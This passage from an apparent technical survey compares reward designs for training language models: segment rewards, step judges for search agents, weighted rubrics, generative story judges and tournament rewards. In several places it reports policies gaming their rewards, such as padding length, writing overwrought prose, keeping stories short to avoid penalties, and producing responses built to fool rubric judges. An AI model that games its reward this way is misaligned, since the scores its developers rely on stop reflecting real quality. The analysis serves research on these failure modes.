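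Where the reward is placed therefore seems to matter when a sentence is bad on its own. However, the test was small, with continuations limited to 48 tokens, enough for only a few sentences. It used no answer key, and the classifier that gave the rewards, Perspective, also produced the final scores. Sentence rewards made Perspective's score easier to improve, but human readers might see a smaller difference.

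### Segment scores learned from whole-response comparisons

Perspective can score half a paragraph because an insult is offensive whatever comes next. Helpfulness is harder to judge from a fragment. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, point out that segments of ordinary text lack a clear criterion for human evaluation, while people can compare full responses more easily. This is the reasoning behind the clear-steps rule. They nevertheless give rewards to segments, without asking anyone to label a segment. Their reward model learns from ordinary picks between two whole responses:

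1. Run a fixed language model over each response and measure, before each token, how uncertain the model is about what comes next. The measure is the entropy, $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$.
2. Start a new segment wherever the entropy exceeds 1.75. With natural logarithms, that is about the uncertainty of an even choice among six tokens.
3. Score each segment, and average the scores into one score for the response.
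4. Fit the averages to the judges' picks with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The segmentation assumes that the rest of a phrase is easy to predict once it has begun, so high uncertainty marks the start of a new one. Segments range from one token to about twenty. Labels exist only for the averages. As with the implicit rewards of Yuan and colleagues, how reward is divided among segments comes from patterns across many responses.

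Training a policy on these scores creates a problem, because PPO adds segment rewards up although the reward model learned from their average. If a typical segment scored +0.5, a policy could earn more by writing more segments. Typical scores may also differ between the start of a response and its end. Yin and colleagues deal with this by normalising each reward according to its location. Segment $t$ of $T$ has location $p = t/T$, and its reward becomes

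$$\tilde r_t = \frac{r_t - \text{Mean}(p)}{\text{Std}(p)}, \qquad \text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \log p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \log p + b_\sigma .$$

The method fits its four constants with a simple regression on existing responses. Suppose $w_\mu$ is 0.2, $b_\mu$ is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4 everywhere. The typical reward is then 0.04 a tenth of the way through the response and 0.5 at the end. A segment with a raw reward of 0.3 gets +0.65 at the first point and −0.5 at the end. A segment gets a positive reward only if its raw reward is above the typical one for its location, so average filler gets roughly zero. The method then divides each segment's reward equally among its tokens.

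Yin and colleagues trained a separate reward model and policy for each unit size. The rewards don't use an answer key. The table gives their results for Phi3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard measure how often a language model judge prefers the policy's finished response to a reference response, and the length-controlled figure corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

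| Unit that receives a reward | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | Average length (characters) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 18.9 | 14.4 | 1,473 | 25.1 |
| Whole response | 27.1 | 29.1 | 2,164 | 31.3 |
| Sentence or clause | 25.6 | 32.9 | 2,626 | 32.8 |
| Segment | 31.1 | 34.5 | 2,257 | 34.0 |
| Token | 27.8 | 26.5 | 1,940 | 27.2 |

Smaller units did not always help. Sentence rewards raised the raw win rate but lowered the length-controlled one, so much of the gain probably came from longer answers. Token rewards gave mixed results on this model, but beat whole-response rewards on two other starting models in both length-controlled and Arena-Hard win rates. Segment rewards did best on all three models. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they raised the Arena-Hard win rate to 30.4%, compared with 18.7% for whole-response rewards.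 The two Llama policies were nearly equal on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, with scores of 7.15 and 7.11.

Two hybrid runs help show where the gain came from. In one, an ordinary preference model, trained on whole responses, scored the segments during training. The policy's length-controlled win rate fell to 14.4%, below its starting point, and its answers shrank to 691 characters on average. In the other, the segment reward model gave a single reward at the end of each response, and the policy reached 27.2%, almost the same as with an ordinary preference model. The segment model was therefore no better at rewarding whole responses, and its advantage appeared when it scored individual segments, as it had been trained to do.

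The gain also depended on the normalisation. Without it, the segment policy reached 19.6%, and two simpler normalisation schemes gave 17.3% and 20.3%. All three are well below the result with a plain whole-response reward, so a developer who copied the segmentation but not the normalisation would have concluded that segment rewards are harmful.

### Averaging over responses that start alike

An earlier section described how to score part of a reply without an answer key by completing it several times and averaging a preference model's scores for the completions. *OpenPRM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method, but reuses responses that have already been sampled. It splits each response into sentences and merges sentences that differ by only a few edits, so the responses to one prompt form a tree that branches where they diverge. Existing preference models score the finished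 responses, and each sentence in the tree gets the average score of all responses that pass through it.

Suppose four replies to the job question open with the same line of sympathy. Two then discuss savings and score 0.9 and 0.7, while the other two tell the person to take the offer and score 0.4 each. Each line gets the average score of the replies that contain it, so the shared opening gets 0.6, the line on savings gets 0.8 and the line on the offer gets 0.4. The new model learns, with the Bradley-Terry loss, to prefer the opening followed by savings to the opening followed by the offer. It trains on such pairs of partial responses and on ordinary pairs of whole responses, including some from mathematics and other subjects with known answers.

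Zhang and colleagues report a 3 to 5% improvement over existing preference models on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. A policy trained on the partial scores might still do badly, because the benchmark only tests judging. As with scored continuations, averaging may reduce noise in the preference models' scores, but it can't correct a bias that the models share.

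Zhang and colleagues also tested how well three existing preference models judged pairs of responses when shown only the first few sentences. On easy chat questions, accuracy rose with more text. On harder chat and reasoning questions, it rose and then fell. They attribute the decline to accumulating errors and also mention a length bias.

A preference model could rank openings fairly well and still be a poor source of segment rewards, so this need not contradict the collapse that Yin and colleagues saw when a whole-response model scored fragments. Choosing between two openings requires only putting them in the right order, and any distortion that affects both equally cancels. PPO, however, uses the scores themselves and adds up many of them within one response.

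### Scoring a turn by the conversation it leads to

In a conversation, the natural step is one turn, and its effects may appear only after the user has replied. *CollabLLM* (2025) simulates how the conversation might continue after a turn and uses a conversation-level reward function to score the result against the user's overall goal. The turn's reward reflects the scores of the conversations it is likely to lead to. Depending on the goal, the conversation-level function could check the result against an answer key or rely on a subjective judgment.

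When a person is deciding whether to leave their job, the policy could give advice at once or ask how many months their savings would cover. A judge who sees only those two replies may well prefer the advice, because it answers what the person asked. Suppose the simulation continues each conversation three times. The conversations that begin with advice score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, an average of 0.5. Those that begin with the question score 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, an average of 0.6. Asking the question therefore earns the higher reward, even though one of its continuations had the lowest score of all six.

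Such a reward is a Q-value, like the soft continuation estimates in mathematics, and Jia and colleagues proved that adding up Q-values can favour the wrong policy. *CollabLLM* fine-tunes the model to distinguish between the future conversations that different responses lead to. Comparing replies at the same point in a conversation avoids the double counting that comes from adding up Q-values, because whatever was already likely before that turn affects every reply's Q-value equally.

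An alternative that requires no simulation is to score the finished conversation and give that score to every turn. The difference between the two methods may be small for a two-turn conversation, but it should grow with length if later turns often repair or undo earlier ones, as in the production lines that Emadi analysed. A weakness of looking ahead is that the simulated user may be more patient or more easily satisfied than a real one. If simulated users rarely give up after a clarifying question, asking such questions will look safer than it is.

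### Naming the errors in a long answer

All the methods so far start from one overall verdict and move it inside the response or the conversation. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues collected new judgements about particular parts of an answer. The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions in a paragraph, using passages supplied with each question. Annotators marked errors of three types, each with its own unit:

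- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, judged for each part of a sentence between commas or semicolons
- facts that are wrong or that the passages don't support, judged for each sentence
- missing information, judged for the whole answer

The researchers chose these units partly because annotators agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence or part of one contained an error, though they often disagreed about the error's exact boundaries.

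Each type had its own reward model. The first two gave +1 for a unit without an error and −1 for a unit with one, while the third scored the whole answer and was trained on comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss. Training used a weighted sum of the three rewards, with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. As a baseline, a single preference model was trained on the same annotators' comparisons of whole answers. Both kinds of labelling took about six minutes per question. A program could not mark the answers against a key, but the supplied passages gave annotators a reliable source for checking facts, which a reader of career advice would not have.

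In a human evaluation on 200 questions, annotators found fewer factual errors and less irrelevance in answers from the policy trained with separate rewards. Training on the preference model also reduced factual errors, but it increased irrelevance. For overall quality, annotators preferred the separate-reward policy on 30.5% of questions (61) and the preference-trained policy on 24.5% (49), and called the other 45% ties. If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly 30% of the time. The separate-reward policy had a clearer lead on completeness, where annotators preferred it on 39 questions and the preference-trained policy on 19.

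Completeness is the only criterion that both systems judged on the whole answer, so step-level scoring can't directly explain why its reward model was more accurate. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the completeness model picked the right answer of a pair 70.9% of the time and the preference model 57.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Both models learned from pairs of whole answers with the same loss. The completeness model did much better because judging which answer leaves out less is a narrower task than judging which is better.

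The experiment therefore changed both the question annotators answered and the unit of text being rewarded, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. Its preference model was also weak, as were its policies, which used T5-large, a model from before the chatbot era. The experiment shows that detailed feedback could beat a vague preference at equal labelling cost, but it is weaker evidence that rewards must be given sentence by sentence.

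The separate rewards also conflicted. Raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers about a third shorter, and the share of sentences that passed the factual reward model fell from 86% to 76%. Removing the relevance reward made answers about three-quarters longer because the policy copied large parts of the passages. Without the factual reward, the policy answered directly, ignored the passages and invented facts.

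The weights determine how long and how cautious an answer should be, whereas a preference model would have learned this from its annotators. Wu and colleagues present this as a way to suit different users, but they acknowledge that defining useful error types for a new task takes considerable manual work. For the job reply, someone would have to decide whether excessive sympathy counts as irrelevance, and how heavily to weigh it against a false statement about notice periods.

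### Search turns with an answer at the end

Step rewards suit search agents better, because a check on the final answer can limit the effect of a bad step judge. Xu and colleagues trained such agents with the generative judge described earlier. Each step is one turn, consisting of the policy's reasoning, its query and the search results, and the judge scores it between 0 and 1. The final answer still has to match the reference exactly.

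Xu and colleagues call their method Principle Process Reward and combine the two signals with a short formula. If turn $t$ has a score of $s_t$, and $o$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, the turn's reward is

$$r_t = s_t + o - 1 .$$

A turn scored 0.8 receives a reward of 0.8 + 1 − 1 = 0.8 if the final answer is right, and 0.8 + 0 − 1 = −0.2 if it is wrong. A turn scored 0.3 receives 0.3 or −0.7. When the final answer is wrong, the judge's score still matters because better turns are penalized less, but no turn can receive a positive reward. The final answer receives a separate reward of 1 if right or 0 if wrong.

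This prevents a policy from gaining reward for searches that look sensible but don't lead to a right answer, but the number of turns still affects the total. One turn scored 0.8 plus a right answer gives 1.8, while two such turns plus a right answer give 2.6. A policy that could already answer correctly could therefore gain reward by searching again. On failed attempts, each extra turn can only lower the total, which creates an incentive to give up early on hard questions. The experiments capped attempts at two or three turns, so there was little opportunity for either behavior.

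The policies answered questions from seven datasets. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with Principle Process Reward answered 37.5% correctly on average, compared with 32.7% for the best earlier method that rewarded only outcomes. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 40.0% and 38.1%. Xu and colleagues report these as relative gains of 15% and 5%.

The choice of judge made a large difference. When other models scored the turns for the 7-billion-parameter policy, average accuracy was between 32.6% and 34.9%, below the best outcome-only methods. One of those judges was the model that Xu and colleagues trained further to make their own. Their trained judge scored about two percentage points higher than that model on labelled steps, which seems too small a lead to explain the whole gap in training results.

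Part of the benefit of training a judge may come from more reliable formatting, and less of it from better judgement. The trained judge nearly always wrote its score in the required format, while the untrained ones did so only 70 to 90% of the time. A missing score can be treated as a low one, so a policy trained with an untrained judge may have received many penalties unrelated to its searches.

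How the signals were combined also mattered. On three datasets with the smaller policy, the full method averaged 49.1%. Using the raw step scores without the formula gave 38.4%, and removing the principles from the judge gave 35.5%. Search-R1, an earlier outcome-only method, averages 42.9% on the same datasets, so adding a step judge carelessly did worse than using none, as with the mathematics PRMs.

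One published example shows an error that step judging caught and another that it missed. The policy was asked whether King Diamond or Bob Marley comes from Europe. It sent the literal word "query" to the search engine but still answered correctly. An outcome reward would have reinforced the useless search along with everything else, whereas the judge gave the turn 1 point out of 6, which the formula turns into a reward of 0.17. But the judge also approved the policy's false statement that King Diamond, who is Danish, is German-born.

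The formula doesn't apply directly to the job reply, because computing $o$ requires a right answer. A preference score could replace $o$, but Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so someone would have to choose the score below which a reply counts as a failure. The guarantee that failed attempts get no reward would then depend on how good that choice is.

### Graded scores are not step scores

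GRPO, as noted earlier, learns nothing from a group of attempts that all receive the same reward. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate how often this happens with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If each of $G$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $p$, they all get the same reward with probability

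$$p^G + (1-p)^G .$$

With a success rate of 0.1 and eight attempts, the chance that all fail is $0.9^8$, or 0.43, and the chance that all succeed is negligible. The policy therefore learns nothing from 43% of such groups, compared with fewer than 1% at a success rate of 0.5. As a result, it learns little from the hardest prompts or from very easy ones.

Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite users' questions as search queries. A fixed search system then fetched passages for each rewrite. Their finer reward has two parts. The first measures how many of the top passages contain a known answer and how high they rank, with penalties for losing the question's meaning or producing a malformed query. The second comes from a language model that scores each rewrite 0, 1 or 2 on four criteria drawn from expert judgements of about 100 examples. The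 weights are 0.35 for keeping the user's intent, 0.25 each for naming the right entities and being specific, and 0.15 for being well formed. A rewrite that gets full marks except for a 1 on specificity scores 0.875 on this second part.

Before training, the researchers used each reward to score the same groups of eight rewrites and counted the groups whose scores varied. They then measured how often each trained rewriter's queries returned an answer in the top three passages.

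| Reward | Groups with varying scores | Answer in the top three passages |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the question left unchanged | not applicable | 71.9% |
| Hit or miss | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded retrieval score only | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded retrieval score and expert criteria | 43.9–44.6% | 73.6–74.0% |

In the paper's main comparison, the share of groups with varying rewards rises from 6.5% to 44%, but grading the retrieval score alone had already raised it to 41.4%. The rewriter trained on that graded score did no better than leaving questions unchanged. Adding the expert criteria raised the share by only about three more points but improved retrieval success by around two points. Bansal and colleagues conclude that variation gives the policy something to learn from, but whether it learns anything useful depends on what the reward measures.

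Their numbers suggest that in most of the uniform groups, every rewrite succeeded. They report that all eight rewrites failed in 18.3% of groups, so if 93.5% of groups had no variation, all eight must have succeeded in roughly three-quarters of groups. The questions on which the hit-or-miss reward gave the policy no guidance were therefore mostly easy ones, where a finer score can still separate a good query from an adequate one.

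The training comparison isn't entirely even, because the runs with graded rewards replaced groups that had no variation with newly sampled ones and the hit-or-miss run did not. This may explain some of the hit-or-miss run's disadvantage. The evidence for a gain from expert criteria is stronger, because both runs in that comparison used graded rewards, but each setting was trained only once. Two language models that saw none of the criteria also rated the final answers slightly higher when the criteria had been part of the reward. Their average rating rose from 0.743 to about 0.755 on a scale from 0 to 1.

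The expert criteria also made training depend less on an arbitrary cutoff for the number of passages. A rewriter trained with only the retrieval score on the top ten passages lost about three points when tested on the top three, and did worse than leaving the questions unchanged. With the criteria included, the loss was under half a point. The criteria apply to the query itself, however many passages the search system returns.

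Bansal and colleagues call their reward "dense", meaning that its scores take many values, whereas Wu and colleagues use the word for rewards after every sentence. Rewriting a query is one step in the larger search system, but it is the policy's whole task, and each rewrite gets one score. The experiment therefore supports giving a complete response a graded score, but doesn't bear on whether to judge its parts. A preference model already produces graded scores, so it would rarely score replies about the job equally.

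The retrieval score used by Bansal and colleagues searches the passages for a known answer to each query, even though they describe their method as not needing one and use "non-verifiable" in their title. The questions and answers came from Natural Questions, a public dataset, and not from finance. Without changing the method, a company whose documents have no answer key could use only the expert criteria, but the retrieval score made up at least 55% of the reward for every rewriter in the comparison.

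## Judging whole responses by criteria, comparison or written critique

A judge can evaluate a response by asking several narrow questions about it. For the reply about leaving a job, the judge could ask whether it deals with money, whether it considers ways to stay, and whether it gives firm advice on too little information. Each question applies to the whole reply, so nobody has to decide where one step ends and the next begins. Wu and colleagues asked one such question when their annotators compared answers for completeness.

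In their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) separate the choice of what to judge from the choice of how detailed the criteria should be. A judge can assess the final output or each step, and in either case the criteria can be holistic (one overall verdict), analytic (a score for each of several qualities) or atomic (a yes-or-no question for each small requirement). The survey classes the step labels of Lightman and colleagues as holistic, because each step gets a single verdict, and HealthBench, a medical benchmark that scores whole answers against physicians' checklists, as atomic. Judging each step can therefore give less information about what is wrong than judging the whole answer.

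### A weighted checklist

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned checklists into a training reward. Each prompt has its own list of $k$ criteria. A language model judge sets $c_j$ to 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and to 0 if it doesn't, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j} .$$

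The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. Avoiding a common mistake, which they call a pitfall, earns 0.9. A short rubric for the job reply might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to check whether they can afford lower pay | 1.0 | Yes, in line two |
| Suggests a way to improve the present job | 0.7 | No |
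| Avoids firm advice that ignores the person's commitments | 0.9 | No, because of line three |

The reply scores 1.0 out of 2.6, or 0.38. Without line three ("take the offer"), it would score 1.9, or 0.73. The rubric shows the fault, but the policy receives only the total score, so credit assignment still depends on comparing attempts.

With one criterion of weight 1, the formula reduces to $r = c_1$. If a program sets $c_1$ to 1 when the final answer matches the key, the result is an ordinary verifiable reward, and the baker solution that ends at 16 bags gets 0. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics generalise verifiable rewards. The formula does, but in the job rubric a model judges whether each criterion is met, and adding those judgments exactly doesn't make them more reliable.

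They also had the judge read the whole list and give one rating from 1 to 10, instead of computing a weighted sum. This version did best overall. The weighted sum is easier to inspect, but they found fixed weights can be brittle.

### Medical and science answers

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, on about 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, both with access to a reference answer for each question. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria per question, and a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers. One question was how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer was to start with about 150. The rubric listed that figure as essential, which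 makes the criterion close to an answer key.

In the main baseline, the same judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Training with rubrics and an overall rating beat this baseline, with relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. HealthBench scores answers by rubric, which favours policies trained to satisfy rubrics. GPQA-Diamond does not give them this advantage, and the gain there was smaller. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

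A further experiment compared rubric writers. It trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from a model that could not see the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric from physicians | 34.8% |
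| Rubric from a model that could see the reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer accounts for most of the improvement over the plain rating. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses rating against a reference, but the difference in their table is 0.3 points. In another test, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without references reached 34.2%, close to the physicians' result, so a strong enough rubric writer may partly make up for a missing reference. There is no agreed reference for the job reply.

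The number of criteria seemed to matter more than the weights. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2% to 34.9%, whereas removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8%. The benefit of a rubric also varied with the judge. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, rubrics raised a policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%, but with a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the difference was 0.1 points.

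These experiments support giving a judge specific criteria instead of asking for a mark out of ten. None of them included a trained preference model, so they don't show whether one trained on many physicians' comparisons would do better or worse than either method.

### What the list leaves out

A reply that mocked the person for staying six years would lose no points under the job rubric, because none of the three criteria concerns kindness. People who compare whole replies can react to such a fault when they see it, but a rubric writer has to anticipate it. A rubric writer can also include the wrong criteria. One science question in the dataset asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The model that wrote the rubric copied the word and included a criterion, weighted 4 out of 5, for explaining what immulcifiers do.

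Adding up criteria also lets minor successes outweigh a major failure. A reply that never mentions money but meets the other two criteria earns 1.6 out of 2.6, or 0.62, which is more than the original reply's 0.38. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a gate that sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. Responses that pass the gate can still earn more by meeting other criteria.

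Yu and colleagues also reduce the judge's role. Their tasks involve questions about images, and only some criteria have checkable answers. For a checkable criterion, a language model copies the relevant value from the response, and a program compares it with the target. The model isn't given the target, so it can't copy the value from there by mistake. A judging model scores the remaining criteria as 0, 0.5 or 1. Neither model is given the image, which makes it harder for them to fill in an answer that the response never gave.

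To find out how much these precautions help, the researchers created 1,000 bad responses, 250 of each kind, and measured how often each version of the system gave them undeserved credit.

| | Full method | Models can see the targets and the relevant context | A judge replaces the program's checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scoring of ordinary responses | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.3% |
| Undeserved credit: no final answer | 11.5% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
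| Undeserved credit: irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Undeserved credit: wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Undeserved credit: written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

The three versions look equally good on ordinary responses but differ on responses that satisfy the judge without doing the task. Training will reinforce such responses if the policy produces them, and a developer who tests a rubric judge only on ordinary responses would miss the problem. Even the full method gave undeserved credit to 18% of the responses designed to fool it.

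Policies trained with the full method averaged 77.7%, 78.1% and 78.2% on 15 benchmarks, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4%, 76.4% and 77.4% for policies trained only on checked final answers. This supports adding criteria to an answer check, but again the comparison didn't include a preference model. A program could check about 61% of the criteria in the data used to train the scoring model, but none of the three in the job rubric. Only the gate would carry over to that rubric, and it would depend on a judge's opinion of whether the reply dealt with money.

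### A written verdict on two stories

A rubric sets the criteria in advance, while a generative judge can decide which criteria matter as it reads. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained such a judge for fiction in *Rewarding Creativity*. It reads the story so far, an outline and two possible continuations, writes an analysis of qualities such as coherence and originality, and picks the better one. They convert its verdicts into rewards.

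1. The policy writes a group of continuations for the same story.
2. A program picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. The judge compares each of the others with the reference.
4. A continuation gets +1 if the judge prefers it to the reference, and −1 if not.

If the reference is the best or the worst in the group, all the others get the same reward, so comparing them gives the policy no training signal. With eight continuations and a consistent judge, this happens a quarter of the time.

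Li and colleagues credit the judge's "rich, multi-dimensional feedback" for their results, but the policy receives only +1 or −1, which is less detailed than an ordinary preference score. The judge's written analysis can therefore help training only by improving the verdicts. Developers can also read the analysis when a verdict looks odd, though the stated reasons may not be sound. The judge first trained on about 1,400 analyses by Gemini-2.5-Pro that reached the same verdict as professional screenwriters, then earned rewards for matching recorded choices. A right choice for a bad reason counted as a success, much like a right answer with a trace error.

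The verdicts did improve. On 500 pairs that screenwriters had compared, the largest version of the judge matched their preferences 68.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. A Bradley-Terry preference model built on the same base model matched them 54.1% of the time. Random guessing would score at least that high about one time in thirty.

Li and colleagues trained two story-writing policies that differed only in the reward model. Human readers preferred the one trained with the generative judge 62.7% of the time, but the other had learned from a preference model that was barely better than chance. The result shows that an informative reward beats a nearly uninformative one. It doesn't show whether written critique would beat a preference model that agreed with screenwriters equally often. The judge-trained policy's 59.1% to 25.4% lead over Gemini-2.5-Pro,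 with the rest ties, is better evidence that the whole method produces stories readers like. It doesn't isolate the judge's effect, because the policy also had extra training on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text.

### A long rubric for long stories

*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) uses a detailed rubric and a strong general-purpose judge, Gemini 3 Flash, instead of training a reward model. The rubric awards up to 100 points for six strengths, including narrative arc, character and voice, and deducts up to 151 for ten weaknesses, such as clichés, contradictions and mechanical errors. The judge can also add or remove up to 8 points for anything the rubric doesn't cover, which partly addresses the problem of unwritten criteria. A story with 80 points for strengths, 25 deducted for weaknesses, a bonus of 2 and an extra penalty of 1 scores 80 − 25 + 2 − 1 = 56.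 Dividing by the maximum of 108 gives 0.52, before further penalties for repetition and for missing the requested length.

The policy, a 9-billion-parameter model, was trained on 1,388 prompts derived from published short stories. In the full method, each GRPO group also contains the human-written story for that prompt. The story's score doesn't affect the group's average but is usually well above it, so training moves the policy toward the story. A different model, GPT-5.4, scored the trained policies on the training rubric and on EQ-Bench Longform, a related rubric by other researchers.

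| Policy | Training rubric | EQ-Bench Longform |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.5 | 42.6 |
| Imitating the human stories | −60.6 | 26.0 |
| GRPO with the rubric | 49.7 | 58.2 |
| GRPO with the rubric and a human story in each group | 52.1 | 59.8 |

Most of the improvement came from the rubric reward, and adding human stories helped mainly with stories much longer than those in training. Rajendhran and colleagues argue that trained preference models become outdated as the policy's writing changes and don't show which qualities have improved, but they didn't train a matched policy with a preference model to test this.

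Their development process shows that a policy can satisfy a list of criteria without writing well. Models that optimised for the rubric's strengths produced purple prose, so the researchers added "overwrought language" to the weaknesses. Very short stories also scored too well, because they contained fewer sentences in which the judge could find faults. The researchers therefore multiplied the reward by the square root of the fraction of the requested length that the story reached, with a floor of 0.15, so a story a quarter as long as requested keeps half its reward.

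The new item on overwrought language at best reduced the problem. In a blinded study of 60 prompts, two readers praised the trained policy's voice but repeatedly found its prose heavy, full of jargon or, in one comment, "too 'try hard'". They also noticed contradictory details and confusing transitions, although the rubric penalises incoherence. Overall they preferred the policy to its starting point, with a win rate of 67.5% when ties count as half. The rate was 51.2%, effectively a draw, against an untrained model three times its size.

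The policy did better under automatic judging. In pairwise comparisons on EQ-Bench Creative, Gemini 3 Flash ranked it third of 14 models, above that larger model and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human study's small size and different mix of prompts may explain some of this difference. But a judge that favors striking prose would produce the same pattern, and Gemini 3 Flash had also supplied the training rewards. The GPT-5.4 scores raise a similar question. On the training rubric, GPT-5.4 gave its own stories an average of 72.4 and the published human stories 68.7, although the researchers had designed the rubric partly to tell human writing from machine writing.

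### Matches against other replies

Comparing a reply with just one other makes its reward depend heavily on a single verdict. *Tournament Style RL*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, instead compares each reply with a small set of reference answers of varying quality, collected and ranked before training. The reward is the share of these comparisons that the reply wins. If a reply to the job question beats seven of ten references, it gets 0.7. One mistaken verdict changes that reward by 0.1, whereas in the storytelling method it turns +1 into −1.

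Because the references stay the same, a score of 0.7 means the same thing throughout training. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) instead has the policy's attempts compete with each other, and warns that its reward curve can't show whether training has converged. If every attempt improves equally, each one's share of wins stays the same. But with fixed references, a policy that beats them all gets 1 for every attempt and has nothing left to learn from.

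More matches don't correct a judge's bias. If the judge favours confident replies, sounding more confident will help a reply in all ten matches. *Tournament Style RL* reports clearly better results than "existing approaches" on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the outputs blindly agreed. The human comparison gives some protection against a biased judge, but it is unclear whether the "existing approaches" included a well-trained preference model.

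Another option is to use only the order in which a judge ranks a group of attempts. *ArenaRL* (2026) gives the attempt with rank $k$, counting from 0 for the best of $N$, a reward of

$$r = 1 - \frac{k}{N-1} ,$$

so four attempts get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. *GOPO* (2026) applies the same idea to an ordinary preference model, on the grounds that Bradley-Terry training mainly teaches which reply is better and the size of the gap is noisy.

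Using ranks instead of raw scores can reverse the direction of training for some replies. Suppose a preference model gives four replies 3.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. With the raw scores, the best reply pulls up the average, so GRPO gives the second-best an advantage of −0.47 and training makes it less probable. With the rank-based *ArenaRL* formula, its advantage is +0.45 and it becomes more probable. Ranking is safer if the score of 3.0 is a fluke, but it discards useful information if the first reply really is much better than the rest. Ranking also doesn't stop GRPO from magnifying trivial differences, since four nearly equal replies still get ranks from first to last.

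### Choosing a reply instead of writing one

Zhang and colleagues change the task instead of the judge. Their multiple-choice method has the policy pick the better of two recorded replies, in the hope that a policy that gets better at recognising good replies will also write them.

Practice at choosing was not enough by itself. Policies trained only on multiple-choice questions improved their reasoning, but their responses became very short, presumably because the task never asks for a long one. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a small amount of ordinary training, in which the policy writes replies and a preference model scores them:

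$$J = \mathbb{E}[\text{correct choice}] + 0.1\;\mathbb{E}[\text{preference score}] .$$

The ordinary part used about a thousand prompts, 5% of a set of 20,000. The baseline policies trained on the full set with the same preference model, a public 8-billion-parameter model trained on established preference datasets. That makes the model a stronger comparison than a bare rating out of ten or the near-chance preference model for stories. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks of conversation, creative writing and instruction-following.

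| Starting model | Before training | Preference model only | Multiple choice plus some preference scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 32.66 | 37.47 | 40.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28.95 | 28.99 | 31.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 35.39 | 37.92 | 38.42 |

The first two models, which already wrote out long reasoning before answering, gained 3.29 and 2.30 points over the preference-model baseline. The third, which did not, gained only 0.50 and did worse on three of the seven benchmarks. These gains are averages across different scales, including marks out of ten and percentages, and AlpacaEval alone accounts for nearly half of the 3.29 points. Response lengths were similar to the baseline's, so a judge's preference for long answers probably doesn't explain the gain.

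The first model's advantage fell to 1.75 points when both methods used prompts from the same preference records, so the prompts explain part of it. The baseline also lacked the information in the recorded preferences. To test the value of that information, Zhang and colleagues trained the same model directly on the preferences with DPO. The resulting average was 33.77, far below either method in the table, but DPO learned from replies that other models had written, while the other methods trained the policy on its own output.

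These results are the best evidence here against relying on a preference model alone, though that baseline may not have been strong in every case. Training with the preference model alone changed the Llama model's average by only 0.04 points. The multiple-choice policies also still needed the preference model to keep their replies from getting shorter.

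## How reliably people and models label steps and whole responses

Every learned reward depends on labels from people or other models. If these labelers judge whole responses reliably but not single steps, a step-level reward will mostly reproduce their mistakes, however well the training algorithm uses it. Step-level rewards have the advantage when labelers judge steps more reliably than whole responses.

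### Marking mistakes with a reference solution

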